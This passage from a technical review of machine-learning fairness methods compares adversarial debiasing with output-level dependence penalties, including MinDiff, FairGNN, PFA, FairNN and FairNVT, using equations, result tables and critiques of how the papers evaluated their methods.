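∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A,

where L_P is the predictor's task loss and both gradients are with respect to the predictor's weights. The first term lowers the task loss and the last raises the adversary's loss. The middle term removes the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient. Without it, a strong task gradient could outweigh the last term, and the step would make S easier to predict.

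This is a dependence penalty that the computer learns instead of calculating from a formula. The best possible adversary has an average cross-entropy of H(S | score), the uncertainty about S that remains once the score is known. Without the score, the uncertainty is H(S). The difference is the mutual information between the score and S:

I(score; S) = H(S) − H(S | score).

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the best adversary does no better than H(S), the mutual information is zero and the score satisfies strong parity. A weaker adversary guarantees less. For example, one that can fit only a straight line to the score removes only the linear relationship between score and group, which for two groups means equal average scores. Penalising the squared mean gap gives the same guarantee without an adversary.

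Their proof that training reaches this point assumes that L_A is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's. They acknowledge that most neural networks don't satisfy this assumption, and describe the training as "hard to get right and often touchy". On the Adult dataset, where they targeted equalised odds, they had to increase α steadily and shrink the predictor's steps to avoid poor solutions. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%.

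### Results on Adult

Liu and colleagues compared the penalties on the Adult dataset, using sex as S and the same small network throughout. The table gives averages and standard deviations over repeated runs (ten in the main experiment). Always predicting a low income would be about 75% accurate.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 85.63 ± 0.34 | 16.52 ± 0.91 |
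| Mean gap | 82.42 ± 0.39 | 1.29 ± 0.95 |
| Mutual information, by formula | 81.81 ± 0.52 | 0.71 ± 0.40 |
| HSIC | 82.89 ± 0.23 | 2.66 ± 0.54 |
| MMD, applied to Z | 81.90 ± 0.68 | 2.47 ± 0.52 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.31 ± 0.47 | 2.42 ± 0.85 |
| Distance covariance | 82.31 ± 0.62 | 4.75 ± 1.67 |
| Maximal correlation, by neural network | 80.13 ± 1.35 | 3.82 ± 0.84 |
| Adversary | 81.58 ± 1.26 | 16.3 ± 7.5 |

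Most of the formulas removed at least three quarters of the parity gap and lowered accuracy by two to four points. The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty kept the most accuracy, though the mean-gap and mutual information penalties produced smaller parity gaps. It was 0.42 points more accurate than HSIC, which had a similar parity gap, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. The penalties differed more in the gap between men's and women's true-positive rates, which was 8.4 points without a penalty, 20.2 with the mean-gap penalty and 2.3 with Cauchy–Schwarz.

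The adversary lowered accuracy by four points and did not change the average parity gap, whose standard deviation was about eight times that under the mean-gap penalty. Liu and colleagues loosely describe such adversaries as taking encoded representations as input, but the standard version of this baseline takes predictions, so the result is not evidence about removing group information from Z. The search over the adversary's weight was also narrower, with ten values between 0.5 and 3.5, compared with fifteen between 0.000001 and 150 for the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty.

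The paper's checks on kernel width raise doubts about how easily others could reproduce the Cauchy–Schwarz result. At a width of 1, accuracy fell to 24.8%, which is the share of high earners in the data, so the model was probably predicting a high income for everyone. At a width of 10, which Liu and colleagues recommend, the parity gap was 20.3 points, larger than with no penalty. But in another of their experiments, the same kernel with a width of 1 gave 84.7% accuracy and a gap of 5.6 points.

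### Stability across datasets

The adversary's instability on Adult is consistent with an earlier, much larger comparison. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets. The methods included mean-gap, mutual-information and HSIC penalties, an adversary on the predictions, and LAFTR, whose adversary takes Z as input. HSIC had the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness overall, though it did relatively worse on images. For most methods, a larger weight reliably gave a smaller gap. The exception was the adversary on the predictions, whose results were scattered and showed no consistent trade-off.

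This evidence supports using a formula rather than an adversary to penalise predictions, but it doesn't support penalising predictions rather than the representation. LAFTR, which applies an adversary to the representation, had the most stable fairness of any method during training. For every method, fairness on the tabular and image data varied more between runs than accuracy did, so a single run is a poor basis for choosing between methods.

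### MinDiff in production

Google has used output penalties in large systems. Its framework, which Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019) named MinDiff in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, applies a correlation or MMD penalty to predictions. The penalty covers only people whose true label is negative, so it targets equal false-positive rates rather than statistical parity. MinDiff can train with group labels on only a fraction of the data.

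On the Adult dataset, over twenty runs, the correlation penalty couldn't bring the gap in false-positive rates below 2 points. An MMD penalty brought it below 1 point with accuracy still above 83%. Prost and colleagues suggest that correlation matches only the mean and variance of the groups' scores, but with two groups, zero correlation requires only equal means.

MinDiff was then used in two unnamed Google products. In a classifier that flags items, the protected group's false-positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD. In a recommender system, the correlation penalty reduced a measure of unequal ranking accuracy by 60%, and MMD cut what remained by 65%. Neither product lost performance on its main task. These results show that the penalty is practical at scale, but they don't measure parity. The parity version applies the same penalty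 to everyone's predictions, whatever their label. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) uses MinDiff as a comparison method and extends it to more than two groups by matching each group's distribution to the overall one.

*Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) found on two datasets that MinDiff improved fairness in smaller networks but not in networks with enough parameters to fit the training data completely. A likely explanation is that such a network gives low scores to every truly negative training example in both groups, so the penalty has no difference to reduce and the unequal errors appear only on new people. A parity penalty may be less affected, because even perfect predictions on the Adult data would reproduce the difference in base rates, about 19 points, and the penalty would still have a difference to reduce.

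### Equal averages and unequal decisions

The most common criticism is that these penalties act on scores, while parity concerns decisions. In the *Retiring ΔDP* experiment on Adult, a penalty nearly closed the gap in average scores but left most of the gap in decisions. A network can halve the mean gap without changing any decisions by moving every score halfway towards a threshold of 0.5. A correlation penalty divides the covariance by the spread of the scores, so shrinking them in this way no longer lowers the penalty, but it still compares only averages.

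One reply is to penalise the whole distribution of scores with MMD, HSIC or Cauchy–Schwarz, since a value of zero means that both groups receive positive decisions at the same rate at every threshold. But training rarely reaches zero, and a small value can still leave a large parity gap. If everyone in one group scores 0.49 and everyone in the other scores 0.51, MMD² with l = 0.1 is only 0.08 out of a maximum of 2, yet the parity gap at a threshold of 0.5 is 100 percentage points.

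Another reply is to penalise something closer to the decision, such as the smoothed threshold in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*. Its formula is σ((f − t)/τ), where t is the threshold and τ controls the steepness of the curve. The difference between the smoothed gap and the true parity gap is then at most

4Lτ·log 2 + 2·exp(−δ/τ),

where L is the highest density of either group's scores within δ of the threshold. For L = 2, τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 5.5 points. A smaller τ tightens it, but concentrates the gradient on fewer people near the threshold. In experiments on equal true-positive rates, training on raw scores instead cost about 0.14 in log-loss on the Adult data at the same level of disparity, compared with a total of about 0.38 for the full method. The fix does require a threshold that is known before training.

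### When full independence is too much

Another objection is that the distributional penalties are stricter than some users want. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel, 2026) considers predictions such as salaries, where the concern may be only that some groups get lower predictions on average. HSIC and adversaries push towards full independence, which also restricts the spread and tails of the predictions and can reduce accuracy after the averages are equal.

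They instead penalise the variance of the average prediction across values of S:

DPVar = Var(E[f | S]).

With two groups this equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)², which is the squared mean gap again, scaled by p(1 − p). When S is continuous or has many dimensions, few people share exactly the same value, so there is no group to average over. Petrulionyte and colleagues train a second network h to predict f from S, and use its output as the estimate of the average. The penalty's gradient for each person is then proportional to h(S) − μ, where μ is the overall average prediction. The penalty therefore lowers predictions for people whose value of S goes with above-average predictions, and raises them for the others. The second network helps to measure the gap and doesn't oppose the first, but adding it makes the method less simple than a closed-form penalty.

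In a simulation, the average of one feature depended on S, while only the variance of another did. Their method removed the first feature and kept the second for prediction, which came close to the best possible trade-off. On 21 semi-synthetic regression tasks, one of the method's two versions most often had the lowest error at each of three limits on DPVar. The advantage was smaller on real data about crime in 1,994 US communities, with ten demographic measurements as S. An HSIC penalty did about as well as both versions on that data over most of the range.

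This objection is weaker for yes-or-no decisions, because the distribution of a binary decision depends only on its average, so equal averages across groups and full independence from group are the same condition. The objection still applies to scores. A bank with one fixed threshold doesn't need equal score distributions, and a distributional penalty may reduce accuracy to achieve parity at thresholds the bank will never use.

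### Noise in small groups

Training estimates the penalty on batches, and a batch may contain very few members of a small group. For the squared mean gap, noise adds a predictable error. If the batch has n₁ and n₀ people from the two groups, the average value of the penalty is

(m₁ − m₀)² + v₁/n₁ + v₀/n₀.

The last two terms are unrelated to fairness, and the network can reduce them by making everyone's scores more alike. Liu and colleagues used batches of 32 on the COMPAS dataset, where the less common sex makes up about 19% of the data, or about six people per batch. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the noise terms together are as large as the penalty for a true gap of 0.09. Larger batches solve this for two groups of reasonable size, but not when the whole training set contains only a few people from a subgroup.

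*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* deals with such subgroups by reducing the penalty wherever a disparity is smaller than about 1.96 times its estimated standard error. The German Credit data, with 500 people in training and 32 subgroups that averaged 16 members, contained almost no statistically certain disparities in true-positive rates. Log-loss stayed near 0.53 up to λ = 20 with this rule but rose to 0.69 without it, the score of a model that gives everyone a probability of 50%. However, a real disparity in a small subgroup may be too uncertain to trigger the penalty, and training then does little to reduce it.

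## The case for using both in one training objective

Researchers who combine the two constraints hope that each will make up for the other's failures. A badly trained adversary can leave group information in the representation Z, and the classifier head may use it to make unequal decisions. An output penalty can equalise the decisions but still leave a lot of group information in Z that the head doesn't use.

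Dai and Wang (2021), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, argue that adversarial training is unstable and that, if it fails to converge, the classifier's decisions may still discriminate. They therefore add a penalty on the predictions, which acts on the deployed head whether or not the adversary has detected a problem. Hu, Iosifidis and colleagues (2020), in *FairNN*, argue that correcting a representation doesn't guarantee a fair classifier, because the learning algorithm can still exploit any remaining differences.

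*FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) argues that a classifier can meet a fairness criterion while its representation Z retains a lot of information about S. Someone can then recover that information, or unfairness can return when a new task reuses Z.

The argument for removing group information from Z matters only to an organisation that shares or reuses its representation. A bank that keeps its encoder and head private can benefit only through its decisions. If it uses both methods, it must also tune a second weight and train with an unstable min-max game, which a closed-form penalty alone would avoid.

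### The joint objective and one training step

Let θ, w and φ be the parameters of the encoder, the head and the adversary. A joint objective has the form

min over θ and w, max over φ: L_task(θ, w) + λ·D(θ, w) + γ·L_adv(θ, φ),

where D is an output penalty and L_adv measures how well the adversary predicts S from Z. With learning rate η, one training step goes as follows:

1. Run a batch through the encoder to get Z, then through the head to get scores and through the adversary to get guesses of S.
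2. Update the adversary: φ ← φ + η·∂L_adv/∂φ.
3. Update the head: w ← w − η·(∂L_task/∂w + λ·∂D/∂w).
4. Update the encoder: θ ← θ − η·(∂L_task/∂θ + λ·∂D/∂θ + γ·∂L_adv/∂θ).

| Term | Encoder | Head | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss | lowers it | lowers it | no effect |
| Output penalty | lowers it | lowers it | no effect |
| Adversarial term | lowers it | no effect | raises it |

Only the encoder responds to all three terms. The gradients show how the two constraints divide the work. Suppose the head and the adversary are both linear, with weight vectors w and u. Let aᵢ = w·zᵢ be the number that the head computes for person i before the logistic function, and let hᵢ be the adversary's estimated probability that this person belongs to group 1. If L_adv is the adversary's average log-likelihood over n people, then

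∂D/∂zᵢ = (∂D/∂aᵢ)·w and ∂L_adv/∂zᵢ = (sᵢ − hᵢ)·u/n.

The penalty pushes each person's representation only along w, the direction the head uses. If men and women also differ in a direction the head does not use, the penalty has no gradient there. But the adversary can turn u towards that direction, and training then pushes the encoder to remove the difference.

### FairGNN

Dai and Wang's method, FairGNN, is the clearest early example of a joint objective. It uses a graph neural network to classify people in a social network such as Pokec. Each layer combines a person's features with those of their friends, so the representation Z describes both the person and the people around them.

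Using friendship links to make predictions can widen disparities between groups. In the Pokec-z sample of 67,797 users, more than 95% of the links join people from the same region, so combining each person's data with their friends' data makes people from one region look more alike. A neural network that ignored the links predicted users' field of work with 65.3% accuracy and a parity gap of 3.8 points between regions. A graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard graph network, reached 70.2% accuracy, but its gap was 9.9 points.

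Another difficulty is missing data, since many users don't disclose sensitive attributes. Dai and Wang gave the method the region of only 200 users in Pokec-z and the field of work of 500. FairGNN has four parts:

- The classifier is a graph network that produces Z, with a linear head on top.
- The estimator is a separate graph network, trained on the 200 known regions, which guesses the region of everyone else. Call its guess ŝ.
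- The adversary is a linear classifier that tries to predict ŝ from Z.
- The output penalty is |Cov(ŝ, f)|, the absolute covariance between the guessed region and the score f.

With the adversarial term signed as in the joint objective above, the full objective is

L_task + L_est + α·|Cov(ŝ, f)| + β·L_adv,

where L_est is the estimator's error on the known regions. The published formula subtracts the adversarial term. That is right only if the term is the adversary's cross-entropy loss, but the paper defines it as a log-likelihood, which has the opposite sign. The formula also has the estimator minimise the whole objective. Read literally, this would let the estimator shrink the penalty by making useless guesses, since a constant ŝ has zero covariance with anything. A safer implementation would train the estimator on L_est alone.

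### Why a noisy estimate of S can be enough

The adversary and the penalty both work from guesses, some of which are wrong. Dai and Wang prove that the adversarial term can still produce parity for the true groups under two assumptions:

1. Among people with the same true S, the guess ŝ is independent of Z.
2. The guess is informative: P(S = 1 | ŝ = 1) ≠ P(S = 1 | ŝ = 0).

Call these two probabilities a and b, and let p₁(z) and p₀(z) be the densities of Z in the true groups. By the first assumption, the people with ŝ = 1 are simply a mixture of the true groups, and so are the people with ŝ = 0:

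p(z | ŝ = 1) = a·p₁(z) + (1 − a)·p₀(z),

p(z | ŝ = 0) = b·p₁(z) + (1 − b)·p₀(z).

The adversarial term is at its minimum when these two densities are equal, by the argument given earlier for true groups. Subtracting one from the other then gives

(a − b)·(p₁(z) − p₀(z)) = 0.

Since a ≠ b, the true groups must have the same distribution of Z, and every head on Z satisfies parity.

The same subtraction shows that the total variation distance between the guessed groups is |a − b| times the distance between the true groups. If a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, a distance of 10 points between the true groups shrinks to 6 points between the guessed groups. The adversarial signal is roughly proportional to the square of this distance, so the noisy labels would give the encoder only about 36% of the signal it would get from correct labels.

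Noise weakens the covariance penalty too. Let p be the share of people in group 1, m₁ and m₀ the average scores in the true groups, and t and u the shares of group 1 and group 0 whom the estimator assigns to group 1. Under the first assumption, the guess and the score are related only through S, so

Cov(ŝ, f) = p(1 − p)·(t − u)·(m₁ − m₀).

This is the covariance for correct labels multiplied by t − u. The estimator for Pokec-z had an AUC of 0.80, so t − u could be at most about 0.45 if its scores were roughly normally distributed within each region. The smaller region has about 35% of the users, so a 10-point difference in average scores would give a covariance of 0.35 × 0.65 × 0.45 × 0.10, or about 0.01. A classifier with 70% accuracy typically has a cross-entropy near 0.6, so a penalty of 0.01 with a weight of 1 would hardly affect training. This may partly explain why Dai and Wang set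 α to 100 for the GCN version, though they used only 2 for a version built on a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each link.

The first assumption is the weak point because the estimator and the classifier use the same attributes and friendships. Someone whose profile is typical of the other region is likely to get both a wrong guess from the estimator and an unusual Z, so the guess and Z can remain related within each region. This can happen even though the two networks share no parameters, which is Dai and Wang's reason for saying the assumption generally holds.

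If the assumption fails, a classifier can treat the guessed groups equally even when there is a large gap between the true groups. Suppose each region has 100 people and the estimator guesses the correct group for 80% of them. The table gives an invented pattern of positive decisions.

| | Guessed region 1 | Guessed region 0 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly region 1 | 40 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 60 of 100 |
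| Truly region 0 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 20 of 100 |
| Everyone | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 80 of 200 |

Both guessed groups get positive decisions 40% of the time, so the covariance between guess and decision is zero, even though the true parity gap is 40 percentage points.

The theorem also requires the best possible adversary, but FairGNN's is linear. The best linear adversary does no better than a constant guess whenever the two groups have the same average Z, however much their distributions differ otherwise. So reducing the adversary to a constant guess ensures only equal averages of Z, and zero covariance ensures only equal average scores. Even together, these don't guarantee equal decision rates at a threshold. Dai and Wang also prove that parity makes the covariance zero, so the penalty is compatible with parity, but zero covariance doesn't imply parity. FairGNN's theorems therefore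 don't fully explain the small parity gaps found in its experiments.

In the journal version, *Learning Fair Graph Neural Networks with Limited and Private Sensitive Attribute Information*, Dai and Wang protect privacy by having each user's device flip the reported region with a known probability ρ. These flips satisfy the first assumption by design and give t − u = 1 − 2ρ, which is 0.6 at a flip rate of 20% and 0.2 at 40%.

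Because the flip rate ρ is known, the estimator's training can be corrected for it. If the estimator gives a person probability e of being in group 1, the reported value is 1 with probability (1 − ρ)·e + ρ·(1 − e), and training fits this probability to the reports. With the correction, parity gaps stayed below 2 points at flip rates up to 40%, while the original FairGNN became less fair and less accurate as the flip rate increased.

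### Results and ablation

Dai and Wang tested FairGNN on two Pokec samples and on 403 NBA players linked through Twitter. For the NBA data, the task is to predict whether a player's salary is above the median, and S is whether the player is from the US. The table gives averages over five runs, with accuracy in per cent and the parity gap in percentage points. The last two methods aren't graph networks, but they receive a summary of each person's position in the graph.

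| Method | Pokec-z: accuracy, gap | Pokec-n: accuracy, gap | NBA: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 70.2, 9.9 | 70.5, 9.6 | 71.2, 7.9 |
| FairGNN on a GCN | 70.0, 0.9 | 70.1, 0.8 | 71.1, 1.0 |
| GAT | 70.4, 9.1 | 70.3, 9.4 | 71.9, 10.2 |
| FairGNN on a GAT | 70.1, 0.5 | 70.0, 0.6 | 71.5, 0.7 |
| Adversary on Z only | 68.0, 5.8 | 66.2, 4.1 | 66.0, 4.7 |
| Adversary on the output only | 67.5, 4.7 | 65.6, 3.6 | 65.6, 5.3 |

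FairGNN removed about nine tenths of the gap and lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. But its advantage over the methods in the last two rows is weak evidence that combining constraints helps, because its classifier is also better suited to this kind of data.

The gaps may be larger for people who were not in the training graph. FairGNN trains on the whole graph, so the adversary and the penalty also apply to the test users, though they use estimated regions instead of true ones. The NBA test set has only about 200 players, and on a new sample of that size, even a classifier with no gap in the wider population would usually show a gap of several percentage points by chance.

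The ablation on Pokec-z is better evidence for the combination because it keeps the classifier and the estimator and removes one constraint at a time. With either constraint alone, the parity gap was much smaller than an ordinary graph network's but much larger than FairGNN's. In the journal version, Dai and Wang repeated the test with 20% of the known region labels flipped, and the gap was again larger when either constraint was missing. They attribute this to the two terms acting in different places.

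They tuned each reduced version separately, which makes the test fairer than deleting a term. But they could choose among 28 pairs of weights for the full method, and only seven covariance weights or four adversary weights for the reduced versions. A wider search is more likely to find a good result by luck, so separate evidence is needed on whether such gains remain in a fair comparison.

The rule for choosing which epoch (pass through the data) supplies the final model also affects the results. According to the instructions for Dai and Wang's *FairGNN* code, training considers only epochs in which validation accuracy and AUC exceed set thresholds, then selects the one with the smallest sum of the parity gap and the gap in true-positive rates. In the example for Pokec-z, the thresholds are 69% accuracy and an AUC of 0.76, and training lasts 2,000 epochs. An unstable run can therefore still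 produce a good model if at least one epoch meets the thresholds and has small gaps.

### Two weights with exchanged names

The paper also tests how FairGNN responds to its two weights. In the objective, α multiplies the covariance penalty and β multiplies the adversarial term, but the discussion of the test swaps the two symbols. The journal version has the same inconsistency.

In the test, β must be the covariance weight. The main experiments used α = 100 and β = 1 for the GCN version, and the example command in the released code uses the same values, but the test covered α only up to 1 and β up to 100. The GAT settings confirm this, since the weights are α = 2 and β = 0.1 in the main experiments but α = 0.1 and β = 2 in a later one.

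With the names corrected, the results support the argument for adding a penalty. As the adversary's weight rose from 0.0001 to 1, the parity gap first fell and then rose. Dai and Wang attribute the rise to the difficulty of training against a very strong adversarial term. Raising the covariance weight from 1 to 100 consistently reduced the gap. If the names were taken at face value, the covariance penalty would seem to be the unstable part. Accuracy hardly changed while the adversary's weight was at most 0.01 and the covariance weight at most 20, but it fell quickly when both were too large.

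The recommended weights are 0.001–0.01 for the adversary and 5–20 for the covariance. Both versions of FairGNN in the results table used adversary and covariance weights outside these ranges. The test covered only the GAT version on Pokec-z, so the ranges are a poor guide for other networks and data.

### FairGNN in later benchmarks

FairGNN remains a standard comparison method, but methods of its kind did less well in a broader test. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) compared eight methods on nine graphs, with four types of graph network and three stopping rules. Methods that alter training, including FairGNN, tended to improve accuracy, but fairness got worse on several graphs. Methods that alter the data or the links before training more often reduced disparities. The type of network and the stopping rule also had large effects, so FairGNN's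 results with one carefully chosen stopping rule may not hold with another.

The new graphs are also harder than Pokec. In Sasaki's four Pokec graphs, the two regions' base rates differ by less than 7 percentage points, so predictions need to depart only modestly from the labels to reach parity. In the Wikidata graph, where the task is to identify politicians, the base rate is about 21% for women and 77% for men. Sasaki found a much clearer conflict between accuracy and fairness on such graphs than on social networks.

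*FairGSE* (2025) includes FairGNN among seven fairness-aware competitors on Pokec and on a credit dataset, and reports false-positive rates as well as the usual measures. False-positive rates are useful because a classifier can close a parity gap in unhelpful ways, such as by accepting everyone. About 78% of the labels in Sasaki's version of the credit data are positive, so a classifier that accepted everyone would be about 78% accurate with no parity gap, but its false-positive rate would be 100%.

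### The Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy framework

Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan (2026), in *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*, use a joint objective for ordinary tables of data. They treat the constraint on Z as privacy and the constraint on predictions as fairness. Their framework, PFA, has an encoder, a head and an adversary, and the encoder minimises

α·L_task + β·L_fool + γ·|m₁ − m₀|, with α + β + γ = 1,

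where m₁ and m₀ are the groups' average scores. The head minimises the task loss plus the same difference in averages, with equal weights, so changing γ alters only the encoder's training.

L_fool differs from the adversarial terms described so far. If h is the adversary's estimated probability that S = 1, the encoder minimises the average of

−log h − log(1 − h).

L_fool is lowest at h = 0.5, where the adversary is undecided, so it removes the encoder's incentive to make the adversary confidently wrong. Ordinary gradient reversal leaves that incentive in place, even though someone could then recover S by reversing the adversary's guesses.

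PFA also adjusts the three weights automatically. After each training run, it calculates each term's share of the total loss and passes these shares to Adam, a standard optimiser, as if they were gradients. Ekanayake and colleagues intend the term with the largest share to get the largest increase in weight, but Adam divides each gradient by its recent size. At the first update, shares of 60% and 15% therefore produce almost the same increase, and later increases also stay close to each other while the shares are stable. The procedure is better understood as a quick search through 50 settings. On the largest dataset, it took less than a fiftieth of the time that a full grid search took.

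The table gives PFA's results with sex as S. The attack is a separate classifier, trained after PFA to predict sex from PFA's scores.

| Dataset | Gap in the labels (points) | Parity gap (points) | Accuracy (%) | Attack accuracy (%) | Share of the larger sex (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 19.5 | 1.6 | 83.2 | 67.2 | 67 |
| COMPAS | 14.1 | 3.6 | 67.1 | 54.8 | 81 |
| Gender Pay Gap | 14.6 | 1.4 | 91.7 | 65.4 | not reported |
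| German Credit | 7.5 | 2.7 | 81.8 | 62.7 | 69 |
| MEPS | 11.9 | 12.6 | 97.6 | 57.2 | not reported |

On four datasets, the parity gap was much smaller than the gap in the labels. On MEPS, which concerns use of health care, it was slightly larger. The high accuracy makes this almost unavoidable. Within a group, the rate of positive decisions can differ from the base rate by at most the group's error rate, so

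parity gap ≥ gap in the labels − (error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 0).

With groups of equal size, 97.6% accuracy means the two groups' error rates add up to 4.8 points, and the parity gap must be at least 7.1 points. Ekanayake and colleagues argue that PFA found the best trade-off on MEPS because pushing fairness further sharply reduced accuracy. But one of their comparison methods, which adds Gaussian noise to the data, had a gap of 1.8 points at 94.3% accuracy.

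How the runs were chosen may have contributed to this failure, and it makes the other results hard to judge. Ekanayake and colleagues tried 50 settings of PFA for each dataset. They kept those with a parity gap of at most 5 points and an attack accuracy of at most 65%, or the closest available, and averaged the five most accurate. The reported standard deviations therefore describe variation among the five selected settings, not between repeated runs. If they selected settings using the same people as in the final evaluation, the averages are also too favourable.

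### What the leakage test measures

The attack shows no clear leakage on Adult, because always guessing "man" would be equally accurate. Ekanayake and colleagues describe the result as 17.2 points above random because they compare the attack's accuracy with 50%.

The attack's accuracy of 54.8% on COMPAS is stranger, because always guessing "man" would be right 81% of the time, and a classifier trained for accuracy should at least learn to do that. The evaluation may have used balanced data or weighted the sexes equally. Without knowing which, nobody can compare the COMPAS figure with the one for Adult. The German Credit figure is also below the majority share, so it has the same problem.

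More importantly, the attack predicts sex from the score rather than from Z. The head calculates the score from Z, so Z contains at least as much information about sex as the score does, and possibly far more. A penalty on average scores could by itself keep this attack's accuracy low. The test therefore can't show whether the adversary limited what other users of Z could learn about sex, which is the main reason for including an adversary.

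An ablation might have separated the two effects, but PFA's is too flawed to support or refute the combination. Each of its settings turns off one of the three terms, so no run has all three on. The weights are also labelled inconsistently, with β applied to the adversarial term in the objective but to the fairness penalty in the discussion. Several accuracies are implausible. PFA is 67% accurate on COMPAS in the table of main results, but two of the ablation's three settings reach at least 99.8% on the same task, which suggests that the inputs contained the answer or that the evaluation used training data. With both constraints on and no task loss for the encoder, the attack still identified sex on Adult 96% of the time, although nothing in the encoder's training rewarded preserving it.

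### FairNN and FairNVT

Some designs constrain both places without an adversary. FairNN, the 2020 method of Hu and colleagues, trains an encoder together with a decoder that rebuilds X from a ten-dimensional Z. It treats each group's Z as a normal distribution, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₀ in d dimensions, and penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

KL = ½·[log(det Σ₀ / det Σ₁) − d + tr(Σ₀⁻¹Σ₁) + (μ₀ − μ₁)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (μ₀ − μ₁)].

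A value of zero means that the groups have equal means and covariances in Z, which is more than a linear adversary can enforce but less than invariance. At the output, FairNN penalises violations of equalised odds. The full loss is

(1 − α)·L_rec + α·KL + (1 − β)·L_task + β·(FPR gap + FNR gap),

where L_rec is the decoder's error, and the gaps are the differences between groups in false-positive and false-negative rates.

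On Adult, the divergence penalty alone worked better than the equalised-odds penalty alone, and using both worked better still. The final version of FairNN reduced the sum of the two gaps by 8% and raised the true-positive rate for women by 14%, compared with a network that had only the equalised-odds penalty. Part of that improvement may come from a resampling step that Hu and colleagues added at the end. On data about a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, LAFTR had a slightly smaller sum of gaps, but FairNN correctly identified many more of the positive cases.

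FairNN's two constraints conflict if both are taken to their limit. An invariant Z implies parity. With base rates π₁ and π₀, the earlier identity for the true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) shows that parity and equalised odds hold together only if

(π₁ − π₀)·(TPR − FPR) = 0.

On Adult, the base rates for men and women differ by about 19 points. A classifier that satisfied both statistical parity and equalised odds exactly would therefore have equal true and false positive rates, and its decisions would carry no information about income. FairNN's good results come from enforcing both constraints only partially. They show that a joint objective can work for equalised odds, but they are weak evidence about whether one works for parity.

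FairNVT, the method of Tang and colleagues, adds two small trainable modules to a large pretrained image network whose weights stay frozen. One module produces a task representation, and the other produces a sensitive representation trained to predict S. Further loss terms push the two representations apart and reduce the dependence between the task representation and S. FairNVT then adds random noise to the sensitive representation, joins it to the task representation, and passes the result to the head. At the output, it penalises the difference in average scores between groups.

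Tang and colleagues added these components one at a time in experiments on CelebA. The table shows the most accurate setting of each version, with accuracy in per cent and the parity gap in points.

| Version | Smiling, by sex: accuracy, gap | Big nose, by age: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 89.6, 16.4 | 81.2, 30.8 |
| Output penalty | 91.4, 11.1 | 80.7, 22.2 |
| Output penalty and sensitive module | 92.2, 14.4 | 83.0, 27.3 |
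| The same, with separation terms | 92.5, 12.3 | 83.2, 27.2 |
| The same, with noise (full FairNVT) | 93.1, 9.1 | 83.4, 22.9 |

The output penalty alone removed about a third of the gap on smiling and over a quarter on noses. Adding the rest of FairNVT improved both accuracy and parity on smiling. On noses, it raised accuracy by 2.7 points and left the gap about the same. Because each row shows only the most accurate setting, the table doesn't compare the versions at equal accuracy.

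Tang and colleagues also tested leakage from the representations, which Ekanayake and colleagues did not. For smiling, a probe identified sex with 68.3% accuracy from the task representation and 52.1% from the joined representation that the head reads. But the joined representation contains the whole task representation, so a good probe could ignore the noisy part and get at least 68.3%. The lower figure mostly reflects the probe's failure to ignore the noise.

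The parity gap supports the same conclusion. By the bound given in the case for removing group information, a gap of 9.1 points means that someone could guess sex from the head's decisions alone with a balanced accuracy of 54.6%. The probe on the joined representation reached 51.7%. For noses, the corresponding figures are 61.5% and 53.2%. If these probes were run on the same models that the table describes, they were less accurate than guesses based only on the head's yes-or-no decisions.

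The noise also protects only against someone who sees a single draw. The probe's accuracy for sex rose to 63.6% when Tang and colleagues averaged the noisy representation over five draws, and to 92.5% when they averaged it over fifty. Anyone who could run the encoder repeatedly on the same photograph could do the same. Tang and colleagues also warn that the task representation may not be reliable as a debiased input for other tasks. FairNVT's gains are therefore clearer for the original head than for later users of Z.

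## Does a debiased representation make the output penalty redundant?

In theory, a perfectly debiased representation Z makes an output penalty redundant. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2022) gives the usual reasoning that if the groups can't be separated in Z, the predictions of any classifier that uses Z won't depend on group membership either. This holds when Z is invariant across groups, in which case any penalty that compares the groups' scores is already zero. Raising the penalty's weight λ would then change nothing, apart from the effect of noise in small batches.

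In practice, training doesn't remove all group information from the representation Z. If the two groups' distributions of Z differ by 3 percentage points in total variation, no head can have a parity gap above 3 points, and an organisation that tolerates a gap of that size doesn't need the penalty. The dispute is therefore about how much group information trained encoders leave in Z and whether the head uses it.

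### A linear adversary at chance

The linear case can be worked out exactly, and it matters because FairGNN pairs a linear adversary with a covariance penalty. Let the adversary estimate the probability that S = 1 as h(z) = σ(u·z + c), where σ is the logistic function, and let p be the share of people in group 1. An adversary that ignores Z does best by answering p for everyone, which means u = 0. At that point, the gradient of its average cross-entropy with respect to u is

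E[(p − S)·Z] = −Cov(S, Z) = −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the groups' average representations. If no linear adversary can beat the constant answer, this gradient must be zero, so μ₁ = μ₀. The converse also holds, because cross-entropy is convex in u and c, and a convex function has its minimum wherever its gradient is zero.

For any linear head a = w·z + b, the difference between the groups' average values of a is w·(μ₁ − μ₀), which is zero at this optimum because μ₁ = μ₀. A covariance penalty on a is therefore also zero there and adds nothing.

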